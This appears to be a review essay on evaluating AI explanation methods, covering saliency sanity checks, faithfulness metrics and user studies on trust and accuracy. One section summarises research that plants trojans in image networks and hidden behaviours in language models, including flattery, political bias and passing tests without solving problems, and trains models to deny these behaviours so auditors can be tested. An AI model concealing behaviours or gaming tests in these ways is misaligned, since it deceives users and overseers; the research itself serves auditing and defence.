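An explanation of what a system has learned should change if the system loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on heatmaps for image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

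Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from these two failed methods hardly changed no matter how many layers were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using the network.

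The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost immediately. The method multiplies the slopes by the input's distance from the baseline, so the bird's shape shows through even when the slopes are noise. Someone judging by eye could therefore mistake a randomised network's heatmap for a real explanation.

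*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the check depends on the images. If a picture contains only a bird, a faithful heatmap and an edge detector may both outline the bird. The researchers made pictures with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, as did plain gradients. Failing the original check is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Passing also proves little, because even an arbitrary calculation on the weights would give a new result when the weights change.

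### How far the measures agree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that one faithfulness measure ranked highest often came last on another. A researcher's choice of measure can therefore change which method appears best.

*DocXEval* (2026), a newer comparison, found more agreement. It tested explanations of models that interpret documents, and correlated different faithfulness measures' rankings of the explanation methods across datasets, models and settings. Five measures, including faithfulness correlation, agreed strongly with one another. A sixth correlated with those five at about 0.5 to 0.65, and two more showed no correlation with the others. Those two also failed to distinguish reliably between the explanation methods, so their rankings may have been mostly noise.

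The agreement among the five measures is weaker evidence than it appears, because measures that all remove parts of the input can share a bias from the baseline or from the unusual inputs this creates. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) instead turns the explanations into a simple predictor and checks how well it reproduces the system's outputs on new cases. For a given model and dataset, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.45 with the ranking from faithfulness correlation. The two measures differ in how they test an explanation and how they calculate the score, and the experiment could not determine which difference explained the low correlation.

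### Planting the answer

None of these measures compares an explanation with a known right answer. Stefanowski cites experiments by Guidotti in which the right answer was known, and explanation methods missed relevant features or weighted them incorrectly. As in the bail experiment, high fidelity did not guarantee a correct explanation.

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and check which explanation methods reveal it. Because they planted the behaviour, they know what the methods should find. All the methods examine the same altered model, so this is a within-system comparison.

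In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 *trojans* in an image network. A trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer whenever its trigger is present. One trigger, a smiley sticker, made the network classify almost any picture as a bullfrog. Other triggers were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans, or ordinary objects, such as a fork.

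One study tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a sticker, measuring how well each heatmap matched the sticker's position. Most struggled to beat an edge detector. The study also tested nine methods that generate pictures of possible triggers, using 1,000 people who tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and no single method raised people's success rate above 50%. An AI model did worse than people on the same test.

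Casper and colleagues warn that networks learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. They also doubt that failing their test is strong evidence against a method, because the test covers only a few kinds of fault.

#### Hidden behaviours in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained every copy, in one of two ways, not to admit to the behaviour, which produced 56 models.

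An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was hidden. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined or altered the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three points on models with the stronger training against confession.

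A tool could also reveal the right clue without helping the investigator. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into labelled features, found features related to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Scoring only the tool's output would not have revealed this failure.

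#### What planted behaviours may fail to represent

A planted behaviour can leave traces that a natural one would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. The difference in their activations revealed the subject even on unrelated text. An AI investigator given this information identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace.

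In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method affects how easily a model's quirk can be found. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small language models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also made *distilled* models, which learned a quirk only from the answers of a model that already had it. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time for the distilled ones. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four.

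The rankings of the training methods also changed between quirks and between base models. A tool's score on one planted behaviour therefore depends partly on the method used to plant it. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways. Their own models had only about a billion parameters and only trivial quirks.

Behaviours that nobody planted may be harder still. *Would this change your answer?* includes a case in which the language model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. They gave an AI predictor many such cases and asked it whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations did not improve its predictions, though all three had helped uncover planted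 behaviours in earlier work.

The researchers suggest that a planted quirk shows up in the activations as a concept absent from the conversation, such as cakes in a discussion of physics. In the natural cases, the cause was already in the prompt, and the tools' output almost never connected it to the behaviour. But predicting the effect of a known edit is a different task from discovering an unknown behaviour, so the absence of a planted quirk may not be the only reason the tools failed.

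### Do higher scores mean more help for people?

Computed scores are attractive because they are cheaper than experiments with people, as are the simulated users that some researchers use in fraud detection. The scores can replace those experiments only if methods with better scores also help people more.

Colin and colleagues compared six kinds of heatmap on three tasks in a study of 1,150 people. Participants studied a network's outputs with or without heatmaps, then took a forward simulation test, in which they predicted the network's outputs themselves. For a network that told huskies from wolves largely by the background, people's predictions were about a third more accurate with Grad-CAM than without heatmaps. Plain gradients gave one of the smallest improvements on that task but were among the best methods for images of leaves. No method helped people predict how a network would label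 two species of fox.

Methods that scored higher on faithfulness, measured by deletion, were not consistently more useful. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Faithfulness also could not explain why heatmaps failed to help with foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail when the categories look alike, because a highlighted ear shows where the network found its evidence but not whether the ear's shape or colour mattered.

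Each task had only six methods, so the correlations are imprecise. The heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity. The result may mean that deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness, or that people do not benefit much from greater faithfulness.

#### Changing only the correctness

To separate these possibilities, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled how correct the explanations were. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line contained a peak for class A or a valley for class B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted part of each line. Depending on the group, the highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part that decided the class, with the rest shifted to one side. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted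 the AI's answers for 20 more without it. They still saw the heatmaps, but these did not give away the answer because they showed only where to look. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average prediction accuracy | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
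| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. All three differences remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five planned comparisons. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7.

Baer and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy between the 70% and 55% groups, and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a sign that below some threshold, further errors in the explanation make little difference. But the 70% group scored only 4.4 points above guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. An easier task might have shown a steady decline.

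The experiment shows that correctness can matter to people, which makes it harder to explain Colin and colleagues' result entirely by people's indifference to correctness. It doesn't support deletion as a measure of correctness, however, because Baer and colleagues defined correctness as overlap with a known location and ran no removal test. They also had no group without heatmaps, so the low scores at 70% and 55% could mean that those heatmaps were useless or that they drew attention away from the right place.

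Even with correct explanations, many participants in the 100% group stayed near chance when predicting the answers, while 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 right. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern, although a rule about wavy lines may be hard to put into words.

Participants' ratings fell less than their performance. In the 100% group, whose heatmaps were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% agreed, although these groups predicted little better than chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the 100% group, but most of the correlations were close to zero in the other groups, so the ratings were little help in identifying who had been misled.

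## What if people prefer one method but perform better with another?

When people prefer one explanation but perform better with another, whoever is choosing between them has to decide which result to act on. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found this split when people judged the fat content of food with an AI's help.

### Examples or ingredient lists

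Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, the AI predicted whether fat made up at least a stated percentage of the nutrients. Its explanations either gave four examples of other meals that it classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations had examples for 12 meals and ingredient lists for the other 12.

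In the first experiment, 183 people took a forward simulation test. They saw the meal, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw the answer alone and 18 had no help from the AI.

| Task | Measure | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
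| Predicting the AI | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, people trusted and preferred the examples when they had to predict what the AI would decide, but they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists when they made the decision themselves. Yet in the decision task, they caught significantly more of the AI's errors with the examples. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

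People did better with examples than with lists only when the AI was wrong, and each person saw only three errors with each kind of explanation. The AI was right 75% of the time, so overall accuracy works out to about 74% with examples and 73% with lists, not a significant difference. When the AI was right, people did three points better with lists, but this could be chance. If the difference is real, and a better AI didn't change how accurate people were when it was right or when it was wrong, lists would lead to better decisions overall once the AI was right more than 83% of the time.

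The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. Buçinca and colleagues used a simulated AI with preset errors instead of a trained model, and they presented the two kinds of explanation as two AIs. A participant who agreed more strongly with "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food" after seeing ingredient lists may have thought she was rating a better AI rather than a better explanation of the same one.

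### Mental effort

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much work people were willing to do. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, so people favoured the kind that took less effort. They rated the lists as slightly more demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). People judging a meal for themselves can ignore the explanation, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that they found the lists too much work, accepted the AI's answer instead and so missed more of its errors. People may also have thought the AI more competent when it gave lists because those explanations demanded more thought.

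This account is plausible, but the decision experiment did not measure mental demand. The other evidence comes from 11 people, mostly graduate students, who talked aloud while doing the decision task. Eight of them preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking made them study the explanations more closely, but their preferences may also have differed because they were a different kind of participant. Many of the 11 thought examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often when they saw examples. This is the opposite of the main result.

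A follow-up, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested whether designs that make people think reduce overreliance. Its 199 participants looked at a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. Simple designs just showed a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation, while forcing designs made people engage first, for example by having them wait for the suggestion. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% with the forcing designs. In these cases, they found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple designs and 27% with the forcing designs, while people without an AI found it 49% of the time.

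Across all cases, people performed similarly with the two groups of designs. Average trust was 3.91 with the simple designs and 3.72 with the others, not a significant difference. The experiment supports the idea that attention affects how many errors people catch, but it did not compare examples with ingredient lists.

### Partial agreement and other splits

Ratings and performance sometimes rise together. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 286 people answered common-sense questions with advice from a virtual agent that was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. Each person saw either no explanation or one of seven kinds, all written by the researchers. They then filled in a 30-item scale on how understandable and usable the explanations were. Scores correlated with trust at 0.56 and with the number of correct answers at 0.15. The second correlation is real but small, corresponding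 to about 2% of the variation in correct answers.

Average scale scores ranged from 145 for a table of probabilities to 177 for counterfactuals, but accuracy and trust did not differ significantly between methods. A designer who chose counterfactuals for their high score would have no evidence that they led to better answers. People who had seen no explanations averaged 158 on a scale about explanations, so the scores must partly reflect something other than the explanations, such as people's opinion of the agent.

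Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, found a clearer split between preference and performance. They asked 231 people to predict what a simulated self-driving car would do next on a highway, first without an explanation and then with one. Each person saw the car's driving policy as a decision tree, a plain text, a tidier text or a computer program. All four came from the same tree, so their content was much the same. People predicted significantly more of the car's actions correctly with the tree than with either text, yet they rated the tidier text as more useful than the tree. Trust did not differ significantly.

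The texts did relatively better, in both predictions and ratings, among people with less experience of computer science. Ratings also depended on whether participants had seen the car crash, which was unrelated to the explanations. Before the test, half of them watched the car reach the finish line and half watched it crash, although the same policy was driving. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the agent, but their prediction scores were no lower.

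Performance measures can also conflict. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people directed a simulated car through a city with advice that was wrong about 30% of the time. People liked explanations in sentences best, and accepted wrong advice less often with them than with highlighted images. Decision trees were the least popular and took the longest to read, but people made the fewest mistakes in a row with them. Someone who cares about recovering quickly from an error might therefore choose decision trees.

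*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) used a computer model to predict how much different explanations would help someone find their way with incomplete information. People rated the explanations in the order the model predicted, and they took shorter routes with an explanation than without one. Perhaps people judge directions well because they can imagine following them, which is harder with a SHAP chart.

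### Methods, participants and single cases

Whether ratings correlate with performance depends on what the researcher correlates. A correlation across methods shows whether methods with higher average ratings also have higher average scores. A correlation across participants shows whether people who give higher ratings score higher. Researchers can also check whether a participant gives higher ratings on the cases they get right.

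These correlations can have opposite signs. Suppose three loan officers use method A, rate it 5, 6 and 7, and decide 10, 12 and 14 of 20 applications correctly. Three others use method B, rate it 3, 4 and 5, and decide 14, 16 and 18 correctly. Within each group, ratings and scores correlate perfectly. But method A has the higher average rating (6 against 4) and the lower average score (12 against 16), so someone choosing by ratings would pick the method with worse performance.

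Pooling all six officers gives a correlation of −0.2, which describes neither pattern. The top of the correlation formula splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{m,i}(r_{mi}-\bar r)(s_{mi}-\bar s)=\sum_{m,i}(r_{mi}-\bar r_m)(s_{mi}-\bar s_m)+\sum_m n_m(\bar r_m-\bar r)(\bar s_m-\bar s)$$

Here *r* is a rating, *s* is a score, *m* is the method, *i* is the officer and $n_m$ is the number of officers using method *m*. The first part compares officers who use the same method and equals 8. The second compares the methods and equals −12. Their sum is −4, even though officers with higher scores gave higher ratings with each method.

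The correlation of 0.15 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* is across participants, so, as in *Beyond Satisfaction*, it may only mean that people who do well give higher ratings. Ranking the eight conditions by their averages gives a correlation of 0.69 between the scale and trust. That correlation is not statistically significant with only eight conditions, and the differences in trust may be noise.

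Trust and dependence can also be weakly linked across people but change together across conditions. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on automation and found that people who trusted it more did not necessarily depend on it more. When experiments made the automation more reliable, both rose, but trust rose twice as fast as dependence. Those experiments changed the system itself, so they don't show what happens when only the explanation changes.

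Hase and Bansal's ratings gave no clear evidence that people could tell which individual explanations would help them predict an output. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested something similar with step-by-step plans. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions, and 126 people chose the plan they thought would help more, then followed one assigned at random. The majority chose the more helpful plan for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions (guessing would give 50%). Individuals also did about equally well with the plans they had chosen and the plans they had rejected, so differences in personal taste don't explain the result.

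#### Too few methods to correlate

A typical comparison includes only a few methods. Three methods can be ranked in six orders, so two unrelated rankings match exactly one time in six and are exactly reversed just as often. Testing more people makes each method's average more precise but still leaves only three points to correlate. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Kares and colleagues in which ratings, tests of understanding and computed measures disagreed about the best of three saliency-map methods. The experiment shows that disagreement is possible, but it provides little evidence about how often ratings would pick the best method from a new set.

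The correlation between ratings and performance matters when someone wants to use ratings instead of a performance test for methods that nobody has tested yet. A bank choosing among three particular methods doesn't need to know it, since it can compare their performance directly.

#### Whose preference, and whose performance?

Averages can also suggest a conflict that no individual has. In the food experiment, about 41 of the 65 people preferred ingredient lists. Suppose those who preferred lists caught errors equally often with both kinds of explanation, while the 24 who preferred examples had a catch rate 41 percentage points higher with examples. On average, people would do 15 points better with examples, as in the actual results, but nobody would have preferred the explanation that helped them less.

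The published averages don't rule this out. If everyone has used both methods, researchers can check by comparing each person's favourite with that person's results. Silva and colleagues did this with 30 people and found no sign that they performed best with their favourites, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest tendency.

### Explanations that people avoid

People usually rate an explanation after an experimenter has shown it to them. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, instead let participants choose whether to see one. They acted as loan officers for a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of default risk to decide on real $10,000 loans. About 80% chose to see the predictions but only about 45% chose to see explanations, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research.

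When participants earned more if the borrower repaid, they were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. In a condition that drew attention to fairness, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. The difference almost disappeared when the researcher replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. An explanation could show that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, and participants who learned this were more likely to override its profit-maximising advice.

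These participants avoided explanations partly because of what they might learn, so low demand doesn't show that an explanation is useless. The experiment also makes it less clear what counts as good performance, because overriding the AI might lose the lender money but treat borrowers more fairly. A score based only on repayment would include the lost money but not the fairer treatment.

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict over fairness. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because of the borrower's two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

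This information makes the explanation more valuable. If the gap caused the label, a participant who knows about the certificate has good reason to discount the AI's warning. The officer who knows that her applicant missed two payments while in hospital also needs to find out whether the missed payments caused the refusal. Yet the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6% after they learned about the certificate. Only when the researcher led them through the reasoning did it rise, by 23.7%. People can therefore undervalue an explanation that would improve their decisions, even when they have no motive to avoid it.

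### Which measure should decide?

One answer is to choose the method people perform better with, because a bank gives its officers explanations to improve their decisions. Buçinca and colleagues come close to this view, since they want ratings to complement performance measures but not replace them. Balepur and colleagues argue that developers should train language models on what helps users, although they warn that ignoring preferences altogether would be paternalistic.

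The main argument for giving ratings their own weight is that people may not use explanations they dislike. Tambwekar and Gombolay argue that perceived usability influences whether people adopt a system. Suppose method A raises accuracy by 4 percentage points when officers read its explanations, but they read them for only 30% of applications, so the overall gain is 1.2 points. Method B raises accuracy by only 2 points when read, but officers read its explanations for 80% of applications, so the overall gain is 1.6 points. In an experiment where everyone had to read the explanations, A would score higher, although B would help the bank more.

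This is a good reason to measure how often people read explanations, and ratings are a poor substitute. Questions about clarity or satisfaction would not have revealed why Chan's participants avoided the explanations. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, people who rated the explanations highly were no more likely to accept the agent's advice. An employer can also change how often people engage with an explanation by redesigning the task, as *To Trust or to Think* did, without choosing the most popular format.

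Ratings should count for more when people's experience is part of the goal, such as when a bank wants rejected applicants to feel fairly treated. If the bank also wants applicants to know what they could change before applying again, it has to test whether they know this. For loan officers, the bank should usually choose the method that leads to the least harm from wrong decisions, as long as officers have time to read the explanations and are willing to use the system.

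So the purpose should determine which measure counts, but researchers need to state that purpose before they see the results. Otherwise, they could call the food experiment a success for ingredient lists by emphasising trust, or for examples by emphasising how people handled the AI's errors. Even "performance" leaves them a choice of measures, because overall accuracy did not distinguish the two methods.

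### Reporting both without one combined score

Combining the measures into a single number hides this choice. Suppose a researcher converts trust in the food experiment to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages it with the share of AI errors that people caught. Ingredient lists score 0.67 for trust and 0.48 for errors, an average of about 0.58. Examples score 0.61 and 0.63, an average of 0.62. Examples have the higher average, but ingredient lists would if trust counted for more than about 71% of the total. Nothing in the data determines the right weight. The average also rises with trust, even when the trust is misplaced.

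A combined score can also rise when people become more confident without learning anything. Tambwekar and Gombolay's main prediction score added a person's confidence for each correct answer, subtracted it for each wrong one, and compared the totals before and after the explanation. If someone gets the same three of four questions right both times, but their confidence on every question rises from 0.4 to 0.8, their score rises from 0.8 to 1.6 even though their predictions are no better. Tambwekar and Gombolay also counted correct answers without weighting them by confidence, which avoids the problem.

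A results table is clearer when each measure has its own row, showing the difference between methods and a confidence interval. If one method is better on every measure that matters, the researcher does not need to weight the measures. If the measures conflict, the researcher can set a limit in advance, such as accepting the more popular method only if it lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. An estimated loss of 1 point, with an interval from a 5-point loss to a 3-point gain, would not meet that limit because the true loss could be more than 2 points. A non-significant difference in accuracy is therefore not enough to justify choosing the more popular method.

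Silva and colleagues used both measures to choose explanations as people worked. Their program kept separate records of which explanations a person liked and which led that person to make mistakes. It converted each record into probabilities for showing the three kinds of explanation, and mixed them:

$$d=\lambda\,d_{\text{preference}}+(1-\lambda)\,d_{\text{performance}}$$

The weight λ was high when the program predicted that the person would take the right turn, so preference mattered most when a mistake was unlikely. In a second experiment, 60 people each tried this mixture and one of four alternatives. When the program chose explanations by preference alone, people accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes than with the mixture, but they more often said they wanted to see the same kind of explanation again. The mixture did not differ significantly from always showing sentences,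 which had done well in the first experiment. The mixture also relied on knowing the right turn at every junction, whereas a bank does not know the right decision when an officer is considering a new loan.

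## What differs between the conditions besides the explanation method?

If a bank's officers decide better with counterfactuals than with SHAP charts, the reason may be that the counterfactuals were shorter or that the researchers paired them with easier applications, rather than the method itself. In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies and sorted what can vary into five groups: the users, the explanation, the model, the task and its setting, and the study design. A within-system comparison should use the same model in every condition, but some comparisons change the model along with the explanation.

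### Do the conditions still share a system?

Some methods need their own model, as Prototype did in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Two models with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. If each is right about 80 of 100 applications but they make entirely different mistakes, they disagree about 40. Researchers can add a control group for each model, which sees the model's predictions without explanations, and compare each method's gain over its control. This requires an extra group of participants, and a gain of 5 points may still be easier to achieve with one model than with the other.

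With a language model, changing the explanation method can change the system's answers even when the model stays the same. The model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. If it reasons before answering, the reasoning becomes part of the input to the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't affect that answer, but the request for an explanation can, because the request is already in the prompt when the model answers.

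*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* asked GPT-4o to make a prediction and then explain it, varying only the style of explanation requested. The three prompts led to the same prediction for 56 of 58 people's incomes and 55 of 58 students' results. The model's settings allowed a little randomness, which may account for some of the differences.

Requests for more demanding explanations can have larger effects on accuracy. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on classifying pictures, with no explanation or with one of four increasingly formal kinds. Average accuracy was 93.8% with no explanation, about 93.6% with ordinary prose and 90.1% with statements in formal logic. Most of the fall came from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. A model's average can also hide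 changes on particular kinds of pictures. Llama 4 Scout's average barely moved (88.5% to 88.9%), but its accuracy on pictures of textures rose from 76.4% to 86.1%, so its accuracy on the other pictures must have fallen.

Whether a model explains before or after answering can also affect its accuracy. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), the order significantly affected GPT-4's accuracy on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of answering first, but did not significantly affect Gemini 1.5's.

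Reasoning often leaves a model's answer unchanged. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing a model's written reasoning changed at most 20% of its answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The highest rate was 52%, for Gemma 2 9B on a test about sport. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), letting models think first changed their usual response (refusing or complying) on at most 30% of prompts. But explanation methods often differ by only a few points, and changing 20% of the answers could easily produce a difference that size.

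A model's own explanations are hard to compare with other methods when the conditions differ in more than the explanation method. Hong and Roth measured how much several kinds of explanation helped a language model predict three other models' answers to questions about a passage. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exact predictions by an average of 21.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for a justification written after the answer and 13.8 for a sentence that an attribution method picked from the passage. The models wrote the step-by-step reasoning under a separate instruction, so their answers may have differed from those in the other conditions. The reasoning also gave the predicting model information that would have helped it predict any model's answers.

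Sometimes the explanation comes from a different system than the answer. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people judged whether answers to reading-comprehension questions were right. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, with one kind of explanation or none. In most conditions the answers came from BERT. In the conditions with human explanations, the people who wrote the explanations also gave the answers, although participants believed that an AI had produced everything. In another condition, ChatGPT explained BERT's answers. It was given the passage, the question and the answer, and told to explain why the answer was correct, so it had no information about how BERT had reached that answer. This may matter, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that models have an advantage in explaining their own behaviour.

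The simplest remedy is to generate each answer once, save it and have every method explain the saved answer. However, this excludes explanations that consist of the reasoning a model uses to reach its answer. To test those, researchers can have the model reason in every condition but show the reasoning in only one. The answers are then identical, but the other methods have to explain a model that reasons, which may be harder. Researchers can also discard cases where the answers differ, as one study of persuasive explanations did. This is easy, but the discarded cases are probably the ones the model was least sure about, where an explanation might have been most useful.

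### Format and content

Suppose a researcher tests SHAP and a counterfactual explanation on the same system, each as a chart and as text. Each condition's score is the percentage of the system's outputs that people predict correctly.

| | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 60 | 68 |
| Counterfactual | 59 | 67 |

Comparing only the SHAP chart with the counterfactual text would put the counterfactual 7 points ahead, but that whole advantage comes from format. Text beats charts by 8 points with both methods, while SHAP beats the counterfactual by 1 point in both formats, which leaves the 7-point difference.

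Testing all four combinations separates the two effects. It needs no more people than a two-group experiment to estimate the average effect of the method, because everyone contributes to that estimate. The expensive part is finding out whether format matters more for one method than for the other. If the counterfactual text had scored 75, text would have helped counterfactuals by 16 points and SHAP by 8. With *n* people in each of the four groups and a variance of σ² between individual scores, the variances of the two estimates are

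$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average effect of method})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{difference between format effects})=\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

so estimating the second as precisely as the first takes four times as many people.

Text isn't always the better format. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's driving experiment, people predicted the car's behavior better from a decision tree than from text with much the same content. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated explanations from LIME, SHAP and two other methods higher on all eight dimensions when a plot accompanied the text. Explanations that scored well as text alone also tended to score well with a plot (correlations of 0.89 to 0.96), so their order changed little. *XAI-Arena* left DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactuals, out of this comparison because it had no version with a plot. Comparing DiCE's text with SHAP's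 text and plot would have mixed a difference in method with a difference in format, as in the example.

#### Attributions rewritten as prose

Many researchers now have a language model turn attributions into prose, which often adds information that wasn't in the chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts, with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average ratings out of 5 rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust in the prediction. But the text also explained how to read the chart, offered an analogy and, in at least one case, added evidence that the system worked. Beside a heatmap of a circuit board, participants read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which could raise trust whatever the format of the explanation.

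The seven charts also came from seven different systems. Ratings of understanding ranged from 3.32 for a SHAP chart about manufacturing quality to 4.26 for highlighted words in a biography. This gap is poor evidence against SHAP because the models and tasks also differed. Truss and colleagues weren't comparing the charts with one another.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) came closer to holding the content fixed. Two language models estimated how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use had been. They chose the right range 41.7% of the time when given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's general performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when also given a prose account of the same information. The difference was not significant, and prose didn't improve accuracy in any of the paper's five experiments. This experiment had no prose-only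 conditions, because the prose would have revealed SHAP values and performance figures that other conditions withheld. A language model probably needs less help with a table of numbers than a loan officer does, so prose might still help people.

Rewriting can also remove information. Hong and Roth presented the same kind of attribution in several ways. The quoted sentence alone produced a gain of 13.8 points. Adding the most important words to it reduced the gain to 8.6, and listing important words alone made almost no difference (−0.3). When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected features as one fluent sentence, the gain was only 2.1 points. The model was instructed to add nothing, but it may have left out details that the quotation preserved.

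When a language model turns an explanation method's output into prose, the choice of model can matter more than the choice of method. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) generated 660 explanations with three language models, which received SHAP values, LIME values or neither, and used language models to rate the results. The choice of writing model accounted for up to half of the variation in ratings, while supplying SHAP or LIME values accounted for about 2%, and only in ratings of relevance to experts. A comparison of SHAP prose with LIME prose therefore needs the same model and prompt for both, and a check that each text reports its method's numbers correctly. Even then, a model that writes a plausible story from the context alone may hide a real difference between the methods.

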